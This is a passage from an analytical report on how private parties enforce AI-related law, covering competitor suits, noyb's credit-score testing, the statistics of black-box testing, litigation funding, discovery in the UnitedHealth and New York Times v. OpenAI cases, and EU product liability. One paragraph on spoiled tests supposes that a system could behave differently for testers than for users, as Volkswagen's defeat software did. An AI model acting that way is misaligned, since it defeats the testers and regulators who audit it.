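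Rivals may have a false advertising claim against a developer that advertises safety tests it never ran, but not against one that skips the tests and says nothing about them. The law may therefore encourage companies to say less about safety. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices more generally, but a private claimant must have lost money or property to sue and cannot recover damages.

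Many advertising disputes go to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a review body within the non-profit BBB National Programs, instead of to court. A competitor pays a fee to challenge an advertisement, the advertiser submits its evidence, and the NAD recommends whether to keep, change or drop the claim. The NAD cannot award damages or force the advertiser to comply, but it can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission if the advertiser refuses.

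In April 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) objected that Apple had advertised Apple Intelligence features as "available now" when some were not. Two months later it criticised Microsoft for using a survey in which up to 75% of users said the Copilot assistant made them more productive, because the survey measured their impressions rather than their output. Both companies agreed to follow the NAD's recommendations. However, the NAD opened both cases through its own monitoring, so they are better evidence that the industry can review AI advertising than that rivals will complain about it.

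### What rivals have no reason to challenge

Selfish motives do not necessarily make a lawsuit less useful. The German pharmacist may have cared more about losing customers to Amazon than about privacy, but the ruling protects customers' health data either way. But competitors bring only the cases that help them. Heuking notes that German competition law does not let companies act as general "guardians of competition" regardless of their own economic interests.

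Companies are especially unlikely to attack a practice they share. If two developers have both trained on pirated books, either would invite a countersuit by suing the other. The suit against Anthropic over its pirated library came from authors, as did a later suit against six AI companies. Consumers brought the antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown in AI development.

A rival may also depend on the company it could sue. Del Castillo describes Spanish publishers' fear that their victory over Meta will damage relations with Google, which sends them readers and funds some of their projects. Google closed its Spanish news service in 2014 after a new law required it to pay publishers. Meta had already ended most of its cooperation with the press, so the publishers had less to lose by suing it. Many small AI companies also depend on a larger developer because they build their products on its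 model.

Even a strong case may produce little public benefit, because two companies can normally settle without a judge's approval, keep the terms secret and leave the disputed practice in place. A German cease-and-desist undertaking is more useful because the company promises to stop the practice, but only the rival that obtained it can claim the penalty for a breach. That rival may later choose not to claim it because it wants to do business with the company.

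Some companies sue mainly to obstruct. Even a weak lawsuit can delay a rival's product, frighten its customers or force it to reveal business secrets. German law discourages this by letting the recipient of an unjustified warning letter recover the cost of its defence. Such a rule deters a large company less when it sues a start-up, because the start-up may run out of money before it wins.

The Spanish publishers and the German pharmacist sued over personal data, and neither had to prove that an AI system was unsafe. Two cases are too few to show how rare safety suits between competitors are, but in such a suit the rival would have to detect a breach and link it to lost sales. Although a rival can buy access to a competitor's model and test how it behaves, it cannot see from the outside whether the developer carried out the risk assessments that the AI Act requires.

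## Do claimants have the skill and money to test AI systems?

A rival company can afford engineers, but most other claimants have few or none. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that has brought hundreds of cases against technology companies and other firms, employs three software developers. Three are often enough, because many breaches can be proved with a few screenshots. But they are too few to find faults that show up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions or runs thousands of trials. Even a claimant who finds such a fault may be unable to pay for the lawsuit.

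### How problems reach a claimant

Consumer associations often start from complaints. Germany's sixteen regional consumer centres recorded 348,126 in 2025, 18% more than the year before, and almost 199,000 of them concerned digital matters, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025* of their federation, vzbv. The federation analyses the complaints to spot bad practices early.

However, these statistics sort complaints by product, and AI is not among the fifteen largest categories, which are led by electricity and clothing. Someone who is refused a phone contract because of a scoring model will probably complain about the phone company, if they complain at all. Complaints are more useful when people know that a system has assessed them. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) uses complaints to examine the new credit score of SCHUFA, a German agency that holds data on about 68 million people. Complaints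 can show that people do not understand their scores, but it is harder to tell from them whether the scores are accurate, since each person sees only their own.

Associations also look for breaches. Between April and July 2025, vzbv and the consumer centres checked 462 websites and found that 26% did not properly explain how they vetted customer reviews. They sent those companies warning letters. Such checks take time but no programming skill, because the checker only has to see whether the required information is on the page.

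People can learn more through an access request under the GDPR, which asks a company for a copy of their personal data. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a TikTok user who discovered this way that the company knew about his use of the gay dating app Grindr. Some companies don't answer properly. AliExpress sent one person a file that opened only once, and WeChat ignored a request. noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, sued Meta for a full copy of his data in 2014 and got a final ruling in December 2025.

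Other leads come from whistleblowers, members of the public and journalists. On 15 July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA kept an undisclosed archive of old consumer records. Six weeks later noyb sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and opened a sign-up list for a possible damages claim, according to PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers* (2026). American law firms sometimes find a possible breach themselves and then advertise for clients.

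### How noyb tested a credit score

Bias in a scoring model is hard to find from one person's complaint or access request, but a group can pool its members' data. In June 2025, noyb asked volunteers to let it request their data from CRIF, an agency that scores the creditworthiness of people in Austria. More than 2,400 agreed, which produced over 28,000 scores. A first evaluation found that men scored significantly worse than women, and people in cities worse than people in the countryside.

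noyb then had a professor of financial mathematics compare the scores with the volunteers' actual finances. According to the interim results in noyb's *CRIF case shows*, the score seemed to have little to do with a person's financial situation. For about 90% of the population, CRIF bases it essentially on age, gender and address.

In a letter to its customers, CRIF defended its method as scientific and said that neither the Austrian data protection authority nor the courts had ever objected to it. It also described noyb's plan as a comparison of scores with incomes. Such a comparison is a problem because a credit score should predict whether people pay their bills, and some people with low incomes always do. The volunteers may also be unusual, because people with bad scores have more reason to take part, and a larger sample would not solve either problem.

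noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF on 9 June 2026, MLex (2026) reports. Before the first hearing, Austria's Supreme Court ruled in several separate cases that CRIF may not use data from address publishers in this way, because the publishers had collected it for another purpose. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) presents this as confirmation of a key allegation in its own suit. So noyb's strongest argument so far concerns the source of the data, and it would hold even if the professor found the scores perfectly accurate.

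### Staff, budgets and experts

At the end of 2025 noyb had twenty staff, ten of them on its legal team, and 460 pending cases. It spent €1.28 million that year, including less than €50,000 on outside lawyers, court fees and similar costs. By late October 2026 it had reduced its pending cases to 408. Most of these are complaints to regulators, which cost less than lawsuits.

The large German associations have more people but many other duties. vzbv has about 250 staff, who also deal with energy prices, food labels and train delays. In 2025 it sent 227 warning letters and filed 103 suits for injunctions and four for collective redress. Verbraucherzentrale NRW gets almost €30 million a year from the state government, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*, but that money also pays for consumer advice across a state of 18 million people. BEUC, the European umbrella group in Brussels, has a few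 dozen staff and mainly coordinates its members. In the United States, Consumer Reports has dozens of laboratories, but it built most of them to test physical products, and it publishes results far more often than it sues.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. None of these associations is likely to have an AI team of that size. But the office has to supervise a whole market, and Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, describe many national authorities as understaffed and short of expertise, though they admit that there is little hard evidence. The regulators' greater advantage is legal, since they can demand access to a system that an association can test only from outside.

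Associations can get technical help from outside. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a report for a group of charitable funders, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) found that many civil society groups lack the technical skills for some of the research needed to enforce the AI Act. They suggested that funders build a network of technologists, match them with groups for well-defined tasks and pay for test cases.

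A lawsuit may also need an expert witness, who has to explain the test to a judge and defend it against the other side's expert. In the United States each side hires its own expert, and the judge can exclude one whose method is unreliable. German courts normally appoint an expert themselves and treat a report paid for by one side as part of that side's argument. An association suing in Germany may therefore pay for its own expert to prepare the case and, if it loses, for the court's expert too. An expert also cannot make up for missing records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the claimants' expert could not analyse age because the data from Workday did not include it.

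### What a black-box test can show

Some breaches can be proved without statistics, because the claimant has to show only that the system can do something unlawful. Three questions were enough to show that the cosmetic clinic's chatbot made up qualifications. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, sued Facebook after inventing a property company and finding that the advertising tool let it hide housing advertisements from families with children.

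Claims about unequal treatment require more cases. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from the north of a city but only 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from the south. A tester would learn almost nothing from ten decisions in each area, because luck alone could easily produce a difference of one or two approvals.

Statisticians usually set two standards for such a test. If the model in fact treats both groups alike, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. If the gap is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which they call 80% power. The number of cases needed in each group is then:

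(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

The first two numbers are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% standards. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary, and 0.1 is the gap between the approval rates. With 385 cases in each group, luck would produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points only one time in twenty, so the tester would usually detect a true gap of 10 points. With 100 cases in each group, the tester would detect it only about 30% of the time. Smaller gaps quickly become expensive to detect because they require more cases. A gap of 5 points (55% against 50%) takes about 1,560 cases per group.

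An association could collect 770 decisions, as noyb's 2,400 volunteers show. But the calculation accounts only for chance. If applicants from the south also have larger debts, an expert has to separate the effect of debt from the effect of address. A tester who compares many groups also has to apply a stricter standard, because twenty comparisons would produce about one false alarm even if the model were fair.

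A tester can rule out debt as the explanation by submitting two invented applications that are identical except for the address. If the model consistently accepts one and rejects the other, the address must be the reason. A single pair can prove that the address matters, but it takes many pairs to show how often. This kind of test is easier to run on a chatbot or an advertising tool than on a bank, because a false loan application may be a crime.

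Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A tester would need about 30,000 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, because the chance that all of them go well is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. With 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing it is less than 10%. Yet if the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, about 1,000 of them contain dangerous advice.

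Even a tester who finds a failure may not know how common such failures are. If exactly one of 30,000 trials fails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,400 to one in 1.2 million. One failure may be enough for an injunction against a clearly unlawful statement, but it would not support an estimate of how many people the chatbot has harmed. The company can search its logs to make that estimate, but whether claimants can obtain the logs depends on disclosure rules.

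Random testing is also the least efficient method. A tester who suspects that a system fails when users mention a particular medicine can limit the tests to that medicine, and may find the failure within an hour. Tips and complaints suggest where to look, so they remain valuable even to a group with good engineers.

### What can spoil a test

The figure of 30,000 trials holds only if the chatbot stays the same during testing. If the tester spreads the trials evenly over ten weeks and the company updates the model every week, each version gets only 3,000 trials, which gives a 26% chance of catching the failure in any one version. The combined result may not describe any version that customers used. The company can then argue that the fault is gone or existed only briefly. A careful tester therefore records the date, the exact wording and, where visible, the model version for every trial, and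 repeats the test after each update.

A system may also behave differently for a tester than for ordinary users. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A chatbot company could also treat suspected test accounts differently, though any difference is more likely to have an innocent cause, such as a new account having no chat history. Using volunteers' real accounts reduces this risk but makes the tests harder to control.

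Many companies' terms of use forbid automated queries, fake accounts or copying large amounts of data, and a company can enforce them by closing a tester's account in the middle of a test. In 2021 Facebook cut off access to its platform for New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which recorded the advertisements they saw, and Facebook said this broke its rules.

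Breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles would not violate the federal law against computer hacking merely by breaching the sites' terms. But a company can still sue for breach of contract, and a small association may not want to risk that. Having many volunteers use the system normally is slower but safer, because a company could hardly object to a customer who asks a question and takes a screenshot.

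### Using AI to enforce the law

AI can do some of this work. A person who needs a minute to judge each of the 30,000 answers in the medical example would take 500 hours to read them all. If a language model read them first and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, a person would have to check only about 300 false alarms and perhaps three real failures, which would take about five hours. The model may also miss some failures, so the tester needs to measure how often it does.

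Micklitz and Sartor focus mainly on how public authorities could use AI, but they also see uses for private groups. Their main example is Claudette, a system for finding unfair clauses in companies' terms and privacy policies. Legal experts labelled sample clauses as fair, potentially unfair or unfair, and the system was trained on these labels to classify clauses in new documents. An association could use such a tool to screen thousands of contracts and have its lawyers read only the suspicious ones.

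They also explain why this approach works less well for AI systems. Claudette checks what a company has written, and a company with a perfect privacy policy may still misuse data. It also depends on public documents. Under the AI Act, authorities can request the technical documentation for a high-risk system, but associations cannot, and the documentation may leave out doubtful practices anyway. Micklitz and Sartor want public institutions to help develop enforcement tools and make them available to private groups.

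In 2024 they stressed that language models were still unreliable enough to need careful human checks. Models have since improved greatly, so a group with three developers can now test far more than it could then. But better models do not give an association the documents it is missing, and the defendant can use the same tools to search for mistakes in the claimant's test.

### Who pays for the case?

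American class action lawyers usually work for a contingency fee. They pay for the investigation and the experts, and if the case succeeds they take a share of the money recovered, often between a quarter and a third. Each side normally bears its own legal costs, so lawyers who lose are not repaid for their own work and spending but don't have to pay the defendant's costs. They can therefore afford to spend a lot on a technical case if the potential damages are large.

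In most of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs, and many countries restrict contingency fees. An association with little money may therefore turn to a litigation funder, an investor that pays the costs in return for part of any award and gets nothing if the case fails.

The Representative Actions Directive lets member states decide whether to allow third-party funding in redress cases, but sets limits if they do. A funder may not influence the association's decisions, including those on settlement, in ways that would harm the consumers. It also may not finance a case against its own competitor or against a company on which it depends. Courts can require the association to refuse or change the funding and, if necessary, reject its standing in that case. Germany also rejects redress suits in which the funder would receive more than 10% of the award.

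Suppose a faulty AI system has cost two million users €20 each. Suppose also, as in the table, that 1% of them would join an opt-in case and that nobody would leave an opt-out case.

| Hypothetical case | Opt-in (1% join) | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| People represented | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Total claim | €400,000 | €40 million |
| Funder's share at 10% | €40,000 | €4 million |
| Funder's share at 25% | €100,000 | €10 million |

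Suppose also that the lawyers and experts cost €1.5 million, that losing would add €1 million for the defendant's costs, and that the chance of winning is 50%. The opt-in case is a hopeless investment because even the whole award would not cover the costs. In the opt-out case, a funder can expect to spend €2 million (its own €1.5 million plus half of the €1 million). A 10% share of the award would bring in an average of €2 million, so the funder would wait years only to break even. A 25% share would bring in an average of €5 million. Recovering costs from the defendant after a win would improve these figures somewhat. A cap on the funder's share protects consumers from greedy funders, but it can also prevent their case from being funded at all.

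The assumption of 1% is realistic. A little over 25,000 people had joined vzbv's redress action over a Facebook data leak by the time of its annual report, although the leak affected millions. Some opt-in cases attract many more people. More than 114,000 joined vzbv's suit over Vodafone's price increase of €5 a month, almost two thirds of everyone in vzbv's 21 pending redress actions. Customers could see that increase on their bills, but few people can spot a flaw in an AI model.

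noyb is trying an opt-in case with larger individual claims. According to noyb's *Secret scoring*, it expects about €500 for each person whom CRIF unlawfully included in its database or scored. Joining costs €39, which noyb will deduct from the compensation only if it wins. If 20,000 people joined and won, the fees would bring in €780,000, or more than half of what noyb spent in the whole of 2025. Until then noyb has to finance the case itself, and it expects years of argument over whether the claim is admissible at all. Most of its income comes from supporting members and individual donations. It therefore prefers cases that it is likely to win, which is sensible for a charity but means that uncertain technical claims may go untested.

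### Ireland's ban on outside funding

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its courts are the obvious place for a case on behalf of consumers across the EU. *A law from 1634 is why Europeans cannot sue Big Tech together* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Politico report, attributes the rarity of such cases to an Irish statute. The statute forbids people to finance a lawsuit in which they have no legitimate interest (maintenance) or to do so for a share of the winnings (champerty). England abolished both offences in 1967, and Ireland is the only EU member state that still has these restrictions. By August 2026, campaigners had filed only one collective action against a big technology company in Ireland.

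The article's title goes too far, since associations have sued Meta, TikTok and Snap in Germany. The ban is also only part of the explanation, because Ireland's law implementing the directive took effect only in April 2024 and few groups have the skill to bring such a case even with funding. But suing outside Ireland can raise doubts about jurisdiction. When vzbv's case over the Facebook leak reached its first hearing in October 2025, it was unclear whether the German court had jurisdiction, and vzbv still listed that question as open in its annual report. A case in Ireland would probably avoid that argument, but an association would have to pay for it without an investor.

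### "Vigilante actions" or neglected harms?

Some critics think that private lawyers already have too much reason to sue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, Goldberg and Hansen oppose new AI laws that would let private parties sue over violations that did not harm them. They adopt the label "vigilante actions" for such suits. They argue that when an AI system makes a mistake, a public official can find out who was at fault and may decide that the developer should simply correct it, while a lawyer who earns money from each violation has no reason to be so patient.

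Goldberg and Hansen's main evidence comes from older laws. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text message, even if it did no damage. Claimants filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. In another example, a woman sued more than 600 hotels because their websites lacked information about disabled access, although she did not intend to stay at any of them. Goldberg and Hansen would allow private suits only by people who have suffered a loss, and would leave violations that injure no one to public authorities.

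These examples show that fixed penalties attract lawsuits, but not how many of the suits lacked merit, since companies may also have made more unlawful calls. The argument applies less well to European associations, which must be non-profit to sue across borders and cannot collect punitive damages under the directive. A German association that wins an injunction gets little more than its costs.

The usual reply is that public authorities lack the money to pursue small harms. An authority with a few AI specialists will probably put a dangerous medical system ahead of a chatbot that costs each customer €20, even if the total loss is €40 million. Regulators can also be slow. In December 2019, noyb complained about the cookie banner on the French website of *Vanity Fair*, and the French data protection authority fined the publisher in November 2025. Goldberg and Hansen answer that injured people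 can already sue under existing law. They can, but someone who has lost €20 will rarely sue alone, and the class actions that solve this problem depend on the profit motive that Goldberg and Hansen distrust.

The woman in the hotel case was a tester, and an association that sends a bank matched applications does much the same thing. A strict injury requirement could stop the person who found the evidence from using it in court. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no flats available, because the law gave her a right to truthful information. The court agreed to take up the hotel case in 2023, but the tester withdrew her claims and the court dismissed the case without deciding whether she had standing.

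Legislators could address part of the criticism by letting testers and associations seek injunctions but not fixed penalties. That would remove most of the reward for suing over trivial errors, but also the money that pays for experts and large tests, which donors or taxpayers would then have to provide.

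## Can claimants get evidence from inside AI companies?

Testing a chatbot from outside can show that it fails, but seldom shows how many real users were affected or whether its developer knew. That information is in the company's logs, test reports and staff messages. US courts can force companies to hand over much of this material, though usually after years of argument. European courts tend to order less disclosure, but in some cases they can presume that a product was defective or a practice discriminatory if the company does not provide an explanation.

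### The facts a claimant needs at the start

A company sued in a US federal court usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and many judges postpone discovery until they have ruled. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. A claimant therefore needs some facts about an AI system before seeing any of the company's records.

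*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, a program owned by the US health insurer UnitedHealth. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

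The claimants allege that UnitedHealth let the program override doctors. They sued in November 2023, and a judge allowed their contract claims to proceed in February 2025, as reported in Clough's *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (2025). Federal Medicare law displaced several other claims. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. To get this far, the claimants needed only those documents and a plausible allegation that software had decided instead, but it still took fifteen months.

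The best-known figure in the complaint is a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of every 100,000 denials, about 200 were appealed and 180 were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 99,800. Somebody would have to examine UnitedHealth's records to find out how many of those were wrong.

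### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

Under the federal rules, claimants can obtain any relevant material that is not privileged, provided the request is proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden. In AI cases, the access factor usually favours the claimants because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

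UnitedHealth first asked to limit discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named claimants. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because the facts about the named claimants overlapped with those about the proposed class. The parties then argued over seven categories of documents and information. Elkins gave the claimants most of what they wanted in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March.

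| Subject | What Elkins ordered | What she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Use of nH Predict | Policies and staff training at skilled nursing facilities since 2017; documents analysing or discussing the program | Policies at types of facility where the insurer does not use the program |
| Design | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and the names of its developers | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
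| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital | UnitedHealth's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend such care | Disciplinary records of all other employees |
| Oversight | Records of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board; government investigations of its use of AI in these decisions | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual decisions | Names of the staff involved in decisions about 300 class members | Names for the whole class, which would run into the thousands |

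UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it began using the program. Elkins wanted the claimants to be able to compare its practices before and after the change. A US Senate investigation helped the claimants get the documents. Elkins cited its finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care had more than doubled after the company began using the program.

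The refusal of the source code does limited harm to these claimants, because their contract claim is about who made the decisions. But it means the case could end without any outsider checking whether nH Predict's forecasts are accurate. Claimants who allege that a model is biased or dangerously designed would have a better argument for seeing its data and code.

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. In May, Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) extended the deadline. The claimants also wanted the price bids that UnitedHealth had submitted to the Medicare agency, because they need them to calculate damages. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth would respond only if they accepted a new defence. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*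 (2026) requires the claimants to request class certification by 31 December 2026 and the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began.

### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that the chatbot reproduced them. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, which the federal court in Manhattan now handles together. OpenAI has had some claims dismissed. For example, it challenged six claims by the publisher Ziff Davis, and District Judge Sidney Stein dismissed two of them and part of a third in his *Opinion & Order* (2025).

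The *Times* began by asking OpenAI, in February 2024, for a list of everything in its training datasets. OpenAI told the court that September that it had no efficient way to search them. It offered instead to let the publishers search the data themselves in a "sandbox", a set of OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Lawyers and experts flew across the country to use it.

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT conversation logs. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million conversations, which it stripped of identifying details. According to *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, OpenAI later tried to hand over only conversations containing search terms related to the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this because other conversations could also bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. If the publishers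 saw only conversations about their articles, they could not work out how often ChatGPT copies those articles or what else people use it for.

Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Wang noted that another judge had made Anthropic hand over five million records in a case brought by music publishers. OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the alleged copying. It said the order would force one of the largest transfers of private information that a US federal district court had ever required.

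Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, the National Law Review reports. He held that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He was persuaded because OpenAI had reduced the sample from billions of conversations to 20 million and removed identifying details, and because a protective order restricted how the publishers could use the logs they received.

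OpenAI had also cited a precedent about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein replied that ChatGPT's users, unlike the people on those calls, had disclosed their words voluntarily. This is the least convincing part of the reply, because people who describe an illness to a chatbot do not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read about it. The details may also identify them even without a name. The protective order does more to protect their privacy, because it limits who can read the logs.

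In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal. Wang had also ordered the company to share its in-house lawyers' messages about deleted training datasets, but Stein set that order aside in February, according to Law360.

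So far the logs have helped OpenAI at least as much as the publishers. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. Outsiders would struggle to detect copying this rare, because a random sample of 30,000 conversations would have less than a 4% chance of including even one copy.

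The publishers dispute whether the sample is representative. Filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), they asked the court in July to punish OpenAI for obstructing discovery. They allege it could search its data all along, and that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some after Wang had ordered it to preserve them. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat substantial copying in ChatGPT's answers as proven. In Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson calls the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy.

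The request was still pending when both sides asked Stein in September to decide central questions without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for that decision in early November. By July the discovery dispute alone had taken at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences, which large newspaper companies can pay for but few consumer associations could.

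### Protective orders and source code

US judges often protect trade secrets by restricting who can see the evidence rather than refusing access to it. A protective order typically lets only the lawyers, independent experts and the court read the most sensitive documents, and only for that lawsuit. The company often makes source code available on an offline computer in a locked room. Experts can read and search the code, but they cannot copy it and may print only a limited number of pages.

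The code of a modern AI model reveals little by itself, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Nobody can read an explanation of a particular answer from the weights, so an expert learns more by running the model under controlled conditions. The publishers' experts did this on a scale that no outside tester could match. According to OpenAI, as reported by PPC Land, they used more than 250 million prompts and had access to unreleased models, but obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in dispute.

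### What Article 18 adds in Europe

Most European countries have no equivalent of US discovery. Article 18 of the Representative Actions Directive lets an association request a disclosure order for evidence it cannot find by itself, but the association must indicate what evidence the company or a third party holds. The order must also follow national procedure, which differs a great deal between countries.

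German courts generally expect a claimant to identify the document it wants and explain why it matters. A request for everything "discussing" an algorithm, like the one that succeeded against UnitedHealth, would probably fail. A company that disobeys a disclosure order in a German redress action risks a fine of up to €250,000, which may be less than it would lose by handing over the evidence. Irish courts can order disclosure of whole categories of documents, but Ireland's ban on outside funding makes such cases hard to finance.

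### An explanation of one decision

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

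The court held that the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data but need not reveal the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A complicated formula would not suffice as an explanation. Telling customers how different data would have changed the result may be enough, for example that they would have passed if they had lived at the same address for longer.

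If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot adopt a blanket rule denying access in such cases, according to the press release reprinted in Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

An association could collect explanations from many volunteers, much as noyb collected their credit scores, and check whether the explanations are consistent. But each explanation covers only one person and comes from the company itself. The right also applies only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. A company can reply that a person made the final decision, as UnitedHealth does in Minnesota. The Court of Justice limited this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, when it held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender relies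 on it heavily.

### The new Product Liability Directive, step by step

People injured by a defective product will soon have a more powerful tool, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive also makes both the defect and the causal link easier to prove.

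Suppose Anna, who has diabetes, uses an AI app to decide how much insulin to inject. A company launches the app in January 2027, and in March it recommends twice the dose she needs. She loses consciousness, falls and breaks her hip. Her claim could proceed as follows:

1. Anna presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. A screenshot of the recommendation, her blood sugar readings and a hospital report should be enough. She does not have to explain why the app was wrong.
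2. She asks the court to order disclosure. The company must then produce the relevant evidence it has, such as her account's logs, its test results and reports of similar errors. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in a form that Anna can understand. The company can in turn ask for relevant evidence from her.
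3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
4. If the company does comply, Anna can still obtain that presumption in two ways. She can prove that the app broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury.
5. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Low blood sugar is typical of too much insulin.
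6. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Anna needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
7. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Its logs might show that Anna entered twice as many carbohydrates as she ate.

The sixth step matters most for AI because, even if the company discloses everything it has, neither side's expert may be able to say why the model doubled the dose. Anna might then lose under the usual rules on proof. According to the directive's preamble, she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. Courts have yet to decide how much evidence makes a defect "likely".

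An association can use these rules in a representative action, because Annex I of the Representative Actions Directive lists product liability. But the new rules compensate only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. They do not cover financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Under these rules, the retailer's customers could not recover their €25 refunds, and a bank's rejected applicants could not sue over a biased score.

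It is also uncertain whether a chatbot counts as defective when it gives dangerous advice. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing dangerous health advice was not a defective product, and the new directive's preamble confirms that information is not a product. If Anna had taken the dose on a general chatbot's advice, its developer would argue that the answer was only information, and she would reply that the defect lay in the software that produced it. Her argument seems stronger because the directive expressly covers software, but no court has ruled on it yet.

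### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people whose losses fall outside product liability. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law compensates, which in many countries could include discrimination or lost income. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

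An applicant who believed that a bank's credit model had wrongly rejected her could have asked the bank and the developer for evidence about the model. If they had refused, she could have asked a court to order them to disclose it, even before suing. She would have had to show that her claim was plausible. If a company had disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. This disclosure duty covered only high-risk systems, but these include credit scoring and hiring software.

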